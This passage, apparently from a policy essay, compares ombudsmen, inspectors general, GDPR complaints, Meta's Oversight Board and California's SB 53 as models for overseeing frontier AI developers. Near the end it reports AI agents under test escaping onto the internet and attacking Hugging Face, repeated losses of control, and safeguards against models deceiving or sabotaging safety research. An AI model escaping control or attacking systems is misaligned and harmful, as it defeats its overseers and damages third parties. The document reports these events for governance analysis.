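Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed threshold. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as now, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, a limit on training would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years to prevent the training of equally capable models. A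 regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and developers would lobby over each change.

Hidden sites may also be harder to find than Iraq's were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing the IAEA's design checks to make sure data centres have no secret rooms, and inspecting suspect sites. But it acknowledges that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which inspectors would struggle to find. If training worked well on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, checks built around AI chips would fail. A ban would strengthen the incentive to spread training out, since developers who are allowed to train openly have little reason to do so.

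Other critics doubt that an AI treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty is politically feasible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left five countries with their nuclear weapons, and those countries choose which of their civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. Nuclear safeguards impose the strictest checks on other countries, but an AI treaty would have to impose them on the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that attempts to stop AI capabilities from spreading are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few hands. They would instead make society more resilient to misuse.

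These objections are strong against a treaty that has to catch every secret project in the world, but weaker against a national regulator that checks a handful of known companies. Such companies need large data centres, customers and investors, so they cannot easily hide their main work. A regulator could also set its limits low enough to account for better methods, though it would then have to inspect some harmless projects.

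Copying remains a problem for both, and chip counts reveal little about how a company uses its most capable models internally. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programmes could work even where training is spread over small clusters, because the people doing it would still know.

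## Investigators who cannot give orders: ombudsmen and inspectors general

Like nuclear inspectors, most ombudsmen cannot enforce their findings, and a public body may refuse the remedy they recommend. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate American government departments, cannot order changes either. Public bodies still accept most of what ombudsmen recommend, but some of the few refusals concern very large sums or sensitive documents. A recommendation to delay an AI model could involve both.

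### From a royal prosecutor to a complaints office

In 1713 King Charles XII of Sweden, who had been abroad for years, appointed an official to make sure that judges and civil servants at home obeyed the law. The post became Chancellor of Justice in 1719 and remained under the king. The constitution of 1809 divided power between the king and the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. It also gave the Riksdag its own ombudsman, so that someone independent of the executive would protect citizens' rights, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*. Like the king's official, the new ombudsman was a prosecutor. Axberger (2009), in *The Original Recipe*, described the office as parliament's independent watchdog, both then and now.

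The Riksdag now elects four ombudsmen for six-year terms. Courts, authorities and their employees must give them the information they request and let them read official records. The ombudsmen can still start legal proceedings, but they mostly publish criticism. Most countries that copied the office in the twentieth century gave their ombudsmen access to files but not the power to prosecute.

In Britain, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about government departments and the health service. It looks for maladministration, which means faults in how a body handled something, such as delay or misleading advice. It cannot rule on whether the policy itself was right. A person complains first to the body concerned, then to the PHSO if the answer is unsatisfactory. Complaints about departments must go through a member of Parliament. Investigators can compel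 witnesses and documents much as a court can, and both sides comment on a draft before the final report.

The PHSO accepted 38,045 complaints for consideration in the year to March 2025, and 9,692 required an investigation, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*. It made 1,274 recommendations. Most of the remedies the report describes are small. For example, the PHSO asked one hospital to apologise and pay £700 to a man who became psychotic on steroids after doctors failed to warn him of the side effects. But one complaint can expose a much wider fault. After a former student complained that the Student Loans Company had not written off her loan as it should have, the company cleared the loans of about 4,000 people.

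### Why public bodies usually comply

English councils acted on 99.9 per cent of formal recommendations in the year to March 2026, though they were late more than 750 times, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. In Wales, public bodies carried out 69 per cent of the recommendations due that year within the target time, according to the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The two figures are not comparable, because only the English one includes late compliance.

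The European Ombudsman, who investigates the institutions of the European Union, reports lower acceptance. In cases closed in 2024, the institutions accepted 89 per cent of her office's proposed solutions and 78 per cent of its suggestions, but only 72 per cent of all its proposals, according to her *Annual Report 2025*. The remaining proposals were formal recommendations, so their acceptance rate must have been below 72 per cent. The office usually makes a formal recommendation after finding maladministration that the institution has not put right, so acceptance seems to be lowest where the two sides disagree most.

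Several things probably explain why compliance is so common. A hospital spends less by apologising and paying a few hundred pounds than by arguing at length. The ombudsman has read the files, so the body cannot easily dispute the facts. A refusal can also bring bad publicity and questions from a parliamentary committee. The PHSO has sent Parliament special reports on non-compliance only about a dozen times in the last decade, according to Beyond The Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents. English courts add some legal pressure by requiring ministers to have "cogent reasons" for rejecting an ombudsman's findings.

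Ombudsmen may also be recommending only what they expect a body to accept, which would raise the acceptance rate without making them more influential. A trivial apology also counts as much in these rates as a payment to millions of people. In February 2026 the British government was asked how often it had rejected compensation recommended by the PHSO since 2010, and it answered that it kept no central record of the recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026).

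### The women's state pension case

In 1995 the British Parliament decided to raise the age at which women receive the state pension from 60 to 65, in steps starting in 2010. The Department for Work and Pensions began writing to the women affected only in April 2009. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) opened an investigation in 2018 and published its final report in March 2024. It found that the department had publicised the change well enough until 2004, but that slow decisions between August 2005 and December 2007 had delayed the letters by 28 months.

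The PHSO examined six sample complaints. It found that the women had lost opportunities to make informed decisions and some of their sense of control over their finances, but had not suffered direct financial loss. It proposed paying each of them £1,000 to £2,950 and providing a remedy for other women who had suffered the same injustice.

The government apologised in December 2024 but refused to pay compensation. The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) challenged the refusal in court. During the case it emerged that officials had not told the minister about a 2007 study with figures on how many people read unsolicited pension letters. The government withdrew its decision in November 2025. To settle the case, it promised to try to make a new decision within 12 weeks and to pay more than half of WASPI's legal costs, according to IFA Magazine's *Victory for WASPI campaigners,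 as Ministers settle judicial review*.

On 29 January 2026 the UK Government again refused to pay compensation. In *Government's new decision* (2026), it accepted that the department had delayed the letters but argued that earlier ones would have made little difference. In the 2007 study, 59 per cent of women in their fifties and 30 per cent of people in their forties had read at least part of a pension forecast sent to them. The government took the midpoint, about 45 per cent, as a rough estimate for the women concerned. It added that most of them already knew the pension age was rising, and that nobody could now establish what each woman had known 20 years ago. Ministers put the cost of a flat payment to everyone at £10.5 billion, according to Which?'s *Waspi ruling*.

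WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026) replies that many women knew the policy was changing but not that it applied to them. It also notes that the department's own papers from 2006 and 2007 described personal letters as necessary and likely to work.

The reading figures do not show that the harm was small. The change affected about 3.6 million women, so 45 per cent would be roughly 1.6 million readers, though some already knew their pension age. The government's better argument against a flat payment is that not every woman had suffered an injustice, as the PHSO agreed. Whichever side is right about the money, the government was at fault and also decided whether the case against it was convincing.

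The ombudsman, Paula Sussex, wrote to a parliamentary committee in February that her office could not compel the government, and that such refusals were rare but could "damage public trust", according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). WASPI has gone back to court, where the ombudsman has defended her report. If WASPI wins, the court can make the government decide a third time but cannot order compensation. The case was still under way in October 2026, when ministers expected it to cost the department about £120,000 plus tax, according to UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026).

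An earlier dispute ended better for the complainants. The insurer Equitable Life nearly collapsed in 2000, and in 2008 the ombudsman found that government regulators had failed to supervise it properly. The government rejected several of the findings, and in 2009 the High Court ruled that some of its reasons were not good enough. After an election, a new government agreed to pay about £1.5 billion towards losses it put at £4.3 billion. The court ruling and the change of government both helped, but most policyholders recovered only part of their losses.

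Public bodies also refuse for reasons other than money. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms have to assess the risks they create. A journalist asked the European Commission for the assessment by X, the social media company. The Commission refused on the general ground that disclosure might harm X's commercial interests and an ongoing investigation, without examining whether it could release any of the document. The European Ombudsman called this maladministration and recommended a proper assessment, but the Commission did not follow her recommendation. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that she closed the case in May 2026 by confirming her finding. By then X had published a redacted version. A regulator that receives risk reports from AI developers could keep them from the public on the same grounds.

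### Ombudsmen that an industry pays for

Some ombudsmen handle complaints against private companies and are funded by the industry. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service covers banks and insurers, which pay for it through a levy and case fees. It has more power than the PHSO because its decision binds the company, up to a financial limit, if the customer accepts it. The companies cannot leave the scheme or withhold their fees. As with the levy that funds America's audit inspectors, the payment gives no single company much influence.

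The risk is greater when a company can choose its scheme or leave it. In 2018 the airline Ryanair ended its agreement with a British complaints scheme during a dispute over compensation for flights cancelled by strikes. Company-funded appeal boards, such as the one Meta created for content decisions, also depend on the company's continued consent.

The American debate about AI has moved towards industry-funded oversight. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, but an AI body would depend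 on a handful, so its fees would have to be compulsory and set by someone other than the developers.

### Inspectors general and the dismissals of 2025

An inspector general works inside a government department but reports both to its head and to Congress. Congress created the first group of these offices under the Inspector General Act of 1978, after the Watergate scandal convinced it that departments needed independent auditors. Inspectors general choose most of their own subjects, whereas most ombudsmen wait for a complaint. They can read the department's records and subpoena documents from outside companies. The head of the department may not stop an investigation, with a few exceptions, mainly for national security.

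Much of the work of inspectors general concerns waste and fraud. Their joint council counted about $93 billion in potential savings for fiscal year 2023, or roughly $26 for every dollar the offices cost. That figure is generous because it includes money that departments would save only if they followed the inspectors' recommendations. Inspectors general also examine how well regulators do their work, as the Transportation Department's did with the FAA before and after the 737 MAX crashes.

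On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence e-mail citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. A law passed in 2022, after Trump had dismissed inspectors general in 2020, required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, but the White House had given neither. It called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025).

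Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, but she did not reinstate them. The plaintiffs had to show irreparable harm, and she did not consider the loss of 30 days in office enough. If she reinstated them, the president could dismiss them again by sending the proper notice, The Washington Times (2025) reports. Reyes left back pay undecided because the Supreme Court was considering a related case about the president's power to dismiss officials.

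The law could therefore have protected the inspectors general for at most a month, and it did not protect them even that long. Congress had specified how a president should remove an inspector general but had not made an improper removal invalid.

### What secures independence

The table compares the formal protections of four kinds of office.

| Office | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who decides the budget |
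|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish ombudsmen | Parliament, for six years | Parliament | Parliament |
| European Ombudsman | European Parliament, for its five-year term | EU Court of Justice, at Parliament's request | European Parliament and member governments |
| PHSO | The monarch, after a vote in the House of Commons, for up to seven years | The monarch, after both houses of Parliament ask for it | Parliament, after talks with the Treasury |
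| Inspectors general of large departments | President, with the Senate's consent, for no fixed term | President, after notice to Congress | Congress, as part of the department's funding |

The ombudsmen come much closer to meeting Madison's tests on appointment and pay, because they mostly depend on parliaments and investigate executives. This gives them real protection in Sweden and the EU, but less in Britain, where the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons. Even so, the PHSO was independent enough to publish a finding that could cost the government billions, and nobody dismissed the ombudsman for it. The PHSO struggled instead to get the government to act on its findings. The American inspectors general had no protection against a president who disliked their work or wanted his own people in their posts.

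There is a case for making watchdogs removable, because an incompetent or partisan inspector with permanent tenure can do damage for years, and voters can't remove one even through the people they elect. Requiring the executive to give reasons for each removal is a sensible compromise if someone outside the executive can test those reasons before the removal takes effect.

In the United States, judges may not allow a powerful agency's leaders to be protected from dismissal. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that limits on the president's power to dismiss members of two agencies were invalid because the members exercised executive power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). An office that only investigates and reports could avoid this difficulty by belonging to Congress. The head of the Government Accountability Office,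 which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give the job of carrying out the laws to an official it can remove. An AI watchdog without the power to give orders would not need that job, which could make its tenure easier to protect.

Even if nobody cuts an ombudsman's budget, it can pay for less investigation each year as complaints increase. The European Ombudsman had €13.8 million in 2024, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Discharge 2024* (2026), and her office has to deal with every complaint it receives. In 2025 it received 2,249 complaints about matters outside its mandate, 62 per cent more than the year before, and it attributes part of the rise to people using AI to help write complaints.

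### An ombudsman or inspector general for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in 2023 that the government explore an AI ombudsman to help people affected by AI systems. Such an office would suit harms that somebody notices, such as a faulty system rejecting a benefit claim. It could trace many similar complaints to one cause, as the PHSO did with the student loans.

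The most serious risks from frontier models may draw no complaints, because outsiders cannot see them and they have not yet hurt anyone. The law could help by letting people complain without having suffered harm themselves, as the European Ombudsman already does, but someone outside would still have to suspect that something is wrong. In 2025 a civil society organisation complained to the Ombudsman about the private bodies that write technical standards for the EU's AI Act, which do not have to disclose who works on the standards. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission supervises these bodies.

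The office would have to start its own investigations into hidden risks. The Swedish, Welsh and European ombudsmen have the power to do this, but the PHSO does not. Even an office with this power may rarely use it. Only 12 of the 492 inquiries the European Ombudsman opened in 2025 began without a complaint. An AI office would therefore need staff and money reserved for inquiries it starts itself, or individual complaints would take up most of its time.

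An AI inspector general could pick a few safety reports that a developer had sent to the regulator and demand the test records behind them. Investigators would look for worse results that the developer had left out, then question the staff who ran the tests. They could also compare the developer's internal list of incidents with those it had reported. They should investigate the regulator too, because a captured regulator is unlikely to report itself. To investigate a developer, they would need a legal right to enter its premises and read its records. Existing inspectors general mostly have such rights only over their own departments.

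Publishing the findings may achieve less with a developer than with a council, which answers to voters and depends on public money. A developer can ignore criticism if its customers and investors do. Some findings will also contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The office could publish its conclusion and give the evidence to a legislative committee in confidence, with an outside judge settling disputes over what to withhold. Otherwise the developer or the regulator could use secrecy to hide the finding itself, much as the Commission relied on X's commercial interests.

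Following a recommendation to delay a major model could cost the developer billions, and the state pension case suggests that voluntary recommendations are least reliable when so much money is at stake. The investigator could still do without the power to give orders if a regulator had it. A law could require every serious finding to go to the regulator, which would have a short deadline to either order the remedy or publish its reasons for refusing. A court could review those reasons, and the remedy would take effect automatically if the regulator missed the deadline. This would stop the developer from judging the case against itself, though a captured regulator could still invent plausible reasons.

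Such deadlines would have to be much shorter than ombudsmen are used to. The PHSO's investigation into state pensions took six years, and the European Ombudsman's inquiries last five months on average. A developer can release a model and replace it with a more capable one in that time, so an AI office would need the power to issue interim warnings during an investigation.

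## The right to contest: complaints, lawsuits and appeal boards

A contestation right is stronger than a complaint to an ombudsman, because the challenger is owed a decision and not just a recommendation. Whether the right works in practice depends on five things:

- Standing, which means that the law allows this person to bring the challenge. If only people who have already suffered harm have standing, nobody can challenge a risk in time to prevent it.
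- Information, since a challenger has to say what the other side did wrong and usually has to prove it.
- A forum that is independent of the party under challenge.
- A deadline, because delay favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are.
- A remedy that makes the party change its conduct.

European data protection law offers all of these except a firm deadline. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, has been using it to bring complaints about Facebook and its parent company, Meta, since 2011, and his cases show how much the lack of a firm deadline matters.

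### Ten years for one complaint

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018. Anyone who believes a company has misused their data can complain to a national regulator, which must investigate as far as is appropriate. If the regulator rejects the complaint, or goes three months without reporting any progress, the complainant can take the regulator to court. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

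A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the lead authority does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national regulators, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the lead authority.

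Schrems was still a student when he asked Facebook for the data it held on him and received 1,222 pages. He sent the Irish regulator more than 20 complaints in 2011 and withdrew them in 2014 without having received a formal decision. He filed his most important complaint in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. It was brought under the law that the GDPR later replaced.

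| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Schrems complains that Facebook sends Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies can get it. The Irish regulator declines to investigate |
| October 2015 | The EU's Court of Justice strikes down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that allowed the transfers, and holds that regulators must examine such complaints |
| May 2016 | The Irish regulator does not rule on Schrems's revised complaint. It sues both Facebook and Schrems to get the courts to settle a legal question first |
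| July 2020 | The Court of Justice strikes down Privacy Shield, which had replaced Safe Harbour |
| July 2022 | The DPC sends the other regulators a draft order to suspend the transfers, without a fine |
| May 2023 | After the European board overrules it, the DPC fines Meta €1.2 billion and gives it five months to suspend the transfers |
| July 2023 | The European Commission approves a third arrangement, which makes the transfers legal again before the five months are up |

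Schrems won twice in the EU's highest court and changed the rules for thousands of other companies. But Meta never had to stop the transfers he had complained about. Meta appealed against the fine, and Irish law does not let the regulator collect it while the appeal is pending.

The DPC had some excuse. In 2013 the Irish commissioner considered himself bound by the European Commission's approval of Safe Harbour, which only the Court of Justice could strike down. Court proceedings took several of the ten years, and no regulator could have sped them up. But the DPC itself chose to sue before ruling on the complaint, which added four years.

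### When other regulators overruled Ireland

A second group of complaints allows a rough comparison between regulators. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, a nonprofit Schrems founded, complained that Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were forcing users to agree to the use of their data. The complaint about Google went to the French regulator, which kept it because Google did not yet take the relevant decisions in Ireland. The French regulator fined Google €50 million eight months later, in January 2019. The complaints about Meta's services went to the Irish regulator, which took more than four and a half years to issue final decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Part of the gap arose because the French regulator did not have to agree its decision with other regulators, but the Irish regulator took more than three years to produce even a draft.

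In that draft, the DPC accepted Meta's central argument that it did not need consent for personalised advertising because its rewritten terms made the advertising part of its contract with the user. The DPC proposed fining Facebook €28 million to €36 million for not explaining this clearly. In December 2022 the board rejected the contract argument, and the fines rose to €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. The board also told the DPC to investigate Meta's use of data more widely. The DPC sued the board over that instruction and lost in January 2025.

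Meta then switched to a different legal justification for the same advertising. In July 2023 Norway's regulator issued a three-month emergency ban on the practice in Norway, and that October the board had the DPC extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Meta responded by offering users a choice between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription, which led to new complaints. A company with good lawyers can thus comply with each ruling and continue most of the conduct, because each new justification has to be challenged in a new case.

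The board also raised Irish fines in cases that had not come from Schrems. In December 2020 the DPC proposed fining WhatsApp up to €50 million for failing to tell users what it did with their data, and the board's ruling the next year led to a fine of €225 million. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the board had overruled three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in major EU-wide cases. The DPC has imposed about €4 billion in fines, far more than any other European regulator, but several of the largest came about because other regulators insisted. Ireland earns a large share of its corporation tax from a few American companies. The regulators who overruled it mostly represented countries that do not, and so provided the protection Madison hoped to get from many separate interests.

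Complainants also had trouble following their own cases. In 2021, according to noyb, the DPC asked it to sign a confidentiality agreement and removed it from a case when it refused.

In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as the DPC's third commissioner. She had been Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and later a senior lobbyist for WhatsApp. The government replied to critics that she had won an open competition. A complainant who loses a case against Meta can now reasonably doubt the DPC's impartiality and has no way to test that doubt, although two other commissioners share the decisions and a former insider may know where to find records a company would rather not disclose. Here the regulator hired from industry, the reverse of KPMG's hiring from its inspector, so a waiting period for officials who leave for industry would not address the problem.

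To reduce delays, the EU adopted a procedural regulation in November 2025 that applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Complainants will have the right to comment on the regulator's preliminary findings. Even the 27-month maximum would be much shorter than Schrems's wait, though appeals and disputes between regulators would take additional time. If the regulator misses the deadline, nothing takes effect automatically, so the complainant would have to go to court again.

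### Suing when the regulator does not

American environmental law lets outsiders bypass a passive regulator. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, anyone whose interests a polluter may harm can sue it for exceeding its permit, after giving the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice. The court can order the polluter to stop and impose penalties, which go to the Treasury, and the loser may have to pay the other side's legal costs. Proof is fairly easy because permit holders must measure their own discharges and file public reports. Outsiders cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently, and polluters have tried to exploit this. When Friends of the Earth gave notice in 1992 that it would sue Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it instead. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing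 fee. The two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal court found that this was not diligent enforcement and let the environmental group continue. The court found that Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times and fined it $405,800, though it put the company's savings from the violations at about $1.1 million. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that residents had standing because reasonable fear of the pollution had kept them from using the river, even though nobody had proved damage to the water. The ruling is a helpful precedent for challenging risks, but the case depended on a numerical limit and on records that the polluter had to publish.

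### An appeal board that the company created

Meta also set up its own Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and added $150 million in 2022. Because the trust pays the members, Meta cannot withhold their salaries after an unwelcome ruling. But the money will eventually run out, and nobody other than Meta has undertaken to replace it. Meta also chose the first co-chairs, who then selected the other members together with the company.

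The board's ruling on a single post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, but the company only has to reply to these within 60 days. Users have no right to a decision, because the board picks its cases. It had received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and decided 20 cases that year, 14 of them against the company.

The board has shown some independence. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol but rejected the open-ended penalty. It gave the company six months to set a definite one, and Facebook chose two years. Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions. When it referred the case, it left out cross-check, a programme that gave prominent accounts extra review before their posts came down. It mentioned the programme only when the board asked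 whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. The board understood the programme's scale only after the Wall Street Journal reported on it that September, and then criticised Facebook for not being fully forthcoming. The board has no power to compel documents, so it depended on what Facebook chose to tell it.

By its own count at its fifth anniversary, the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. That is a respectable rate for a body that cannot order Meta to adopt them, and it includes useful changes, such as telling users which rule they broke. As with ombudsmen, though, the rate gives trivial recommendations the same weight as expensive ones.

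On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on hateful conduct and stop searching automatically for less serious violations. These were probably the largest changes to its content rules since the Oversight Board began, and Meta had not asked the board for a formal opinion. In April the board called the announcement hasty and asked Meta to assess the effects on human rights. The changes stayed in place. Meta may have been right that its old rules removed too much legitimate speech, and a private company is entitled to change its policies. But it had given the board the last word only on individual posts and kept the decisions that mattered most to its business. A similar board at a frontier developer might reopen a wrongly closed account but have no say in whether to release a dangerous model.

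### Who can challenge a frontier developer

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the models of all the frontier developers. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows how outsiders can prompt the Commission to act, along with the two main routes in California, where several leading developers are based.

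| Route | Who can use it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the act, whether harmed or not | A national authority takes the complaint into account |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build products on the model | The AI Office receives a reasoned complaint; the act sets no deadline for a decision |
| AI Act, Article 90 | A scientific panel of independent experts | The Commission may investigate |
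| California's SB 53 | Only the state's attorney general can sue | A court can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, or private parties who have lost money or property | A court can order the company to stop; only public prosecutors can seek penalties |

Article 85 is open to the most people but offers them the weakest remedy. A member of the public can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so the authority can do no more about the model itself than ask the Commission to act. The complainant has no right to a decision on whether the developer broke the law. If the Commission ignored them, they could complain to the European Ombudsman, who could criticise the delay but could not force the Commission to act.

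Companies that build on a model can complain directly to the AI Office under Article 89. They may notice that the model's documentation is wrong or that its behaviour has changed. But they depend on the developer for the model, much as Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing for their jobs, so few will want to accuse the developer.

The scientific panel is the most promising of the three. Its members must be independent of AI developers, and they can send what the act calls a qualified alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the act's criteria for systemic risk and should therefore face stricter duties. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to request it and whether to follow up an alert. The panel would be much harder to ignore if the Commission had to publish its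 reasons whenever it took no action.

People can also file GDPR complaints against AI developers, but only over personal data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their European bases in Ireland, so most of these complaints end up with the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC).

### The Midas Project's allegation

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's first public test came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

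OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first time it had given any model that rating. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, who had concluded that the model lacked such autonomy.

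Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading may still be what its staff had always meant. But OpenAI had written the rule, decided what it meant and run the tests that showed it did not apply. An independent forum could have settled the question by interpreting a few lines of text.

The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the allegation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to bring a case or receive an answer, so The Midas Project cannot find out whether the state rejected its argument, is still considering it or never examined it.

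The group made a second allegation in September, which is easier for outsiders to check. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework to meet the legal requirement, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the safety reports for its next major models, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control. Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing from the reports, but not whether OpenAI assigned them internally.

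### California and four nonprofits go to court

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation anyway and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

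The investigation uncovered facts that no outside group had been able to get. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Yet the state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

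The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants an order forcing OpenAI to stop any practices the court finds unlawful, and this is the remedy most likely to change the company's conduct.

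Four days earlier, without waiting for the state, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the developers know they cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the nonprofits aim to stop the development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

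Standing may be the nonprofits' first obstacle. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission. That could help the nonprofits, but a court may hesitate to decide the future of an industry under a law written mainly to address dishonest business practices. The developers can fairly argue that legislators should make such a decision.

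The nonprofits base much of their case on press reports of incidents and on the developers' own statements, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger in general. To show what a particular company did about it, the nonprofits will need internal records, which they can demand only if the case survives long enough.

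## Insiders who report: whistleblowers and confidential reporting

An overseer that cannot take a company's word depends on insiders. An inspector can count chips and repeat tests, but often only someone who was there can say that a manager left a bad result out of a safety report, or which document to ask for. The nonprofits that sued the AI developers may wait years for internal records whose contents some employees already know. Most people with such knowledge have good reasons to keep quiet. Several Boeing engineers saw part of the danger in MCAS and never told the FAA.

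### Who first exposes a fraud

The best evidence on how much outsiders learn from employees comes from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) started from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. It kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for under $3 million, along with a few other groups. That left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all of which were settled without a verdict.

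For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles and credited whoever started the events that exposed the fraud, even when someone else became famous for it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company's own managers or board revealed the fraud. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

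| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 17% |
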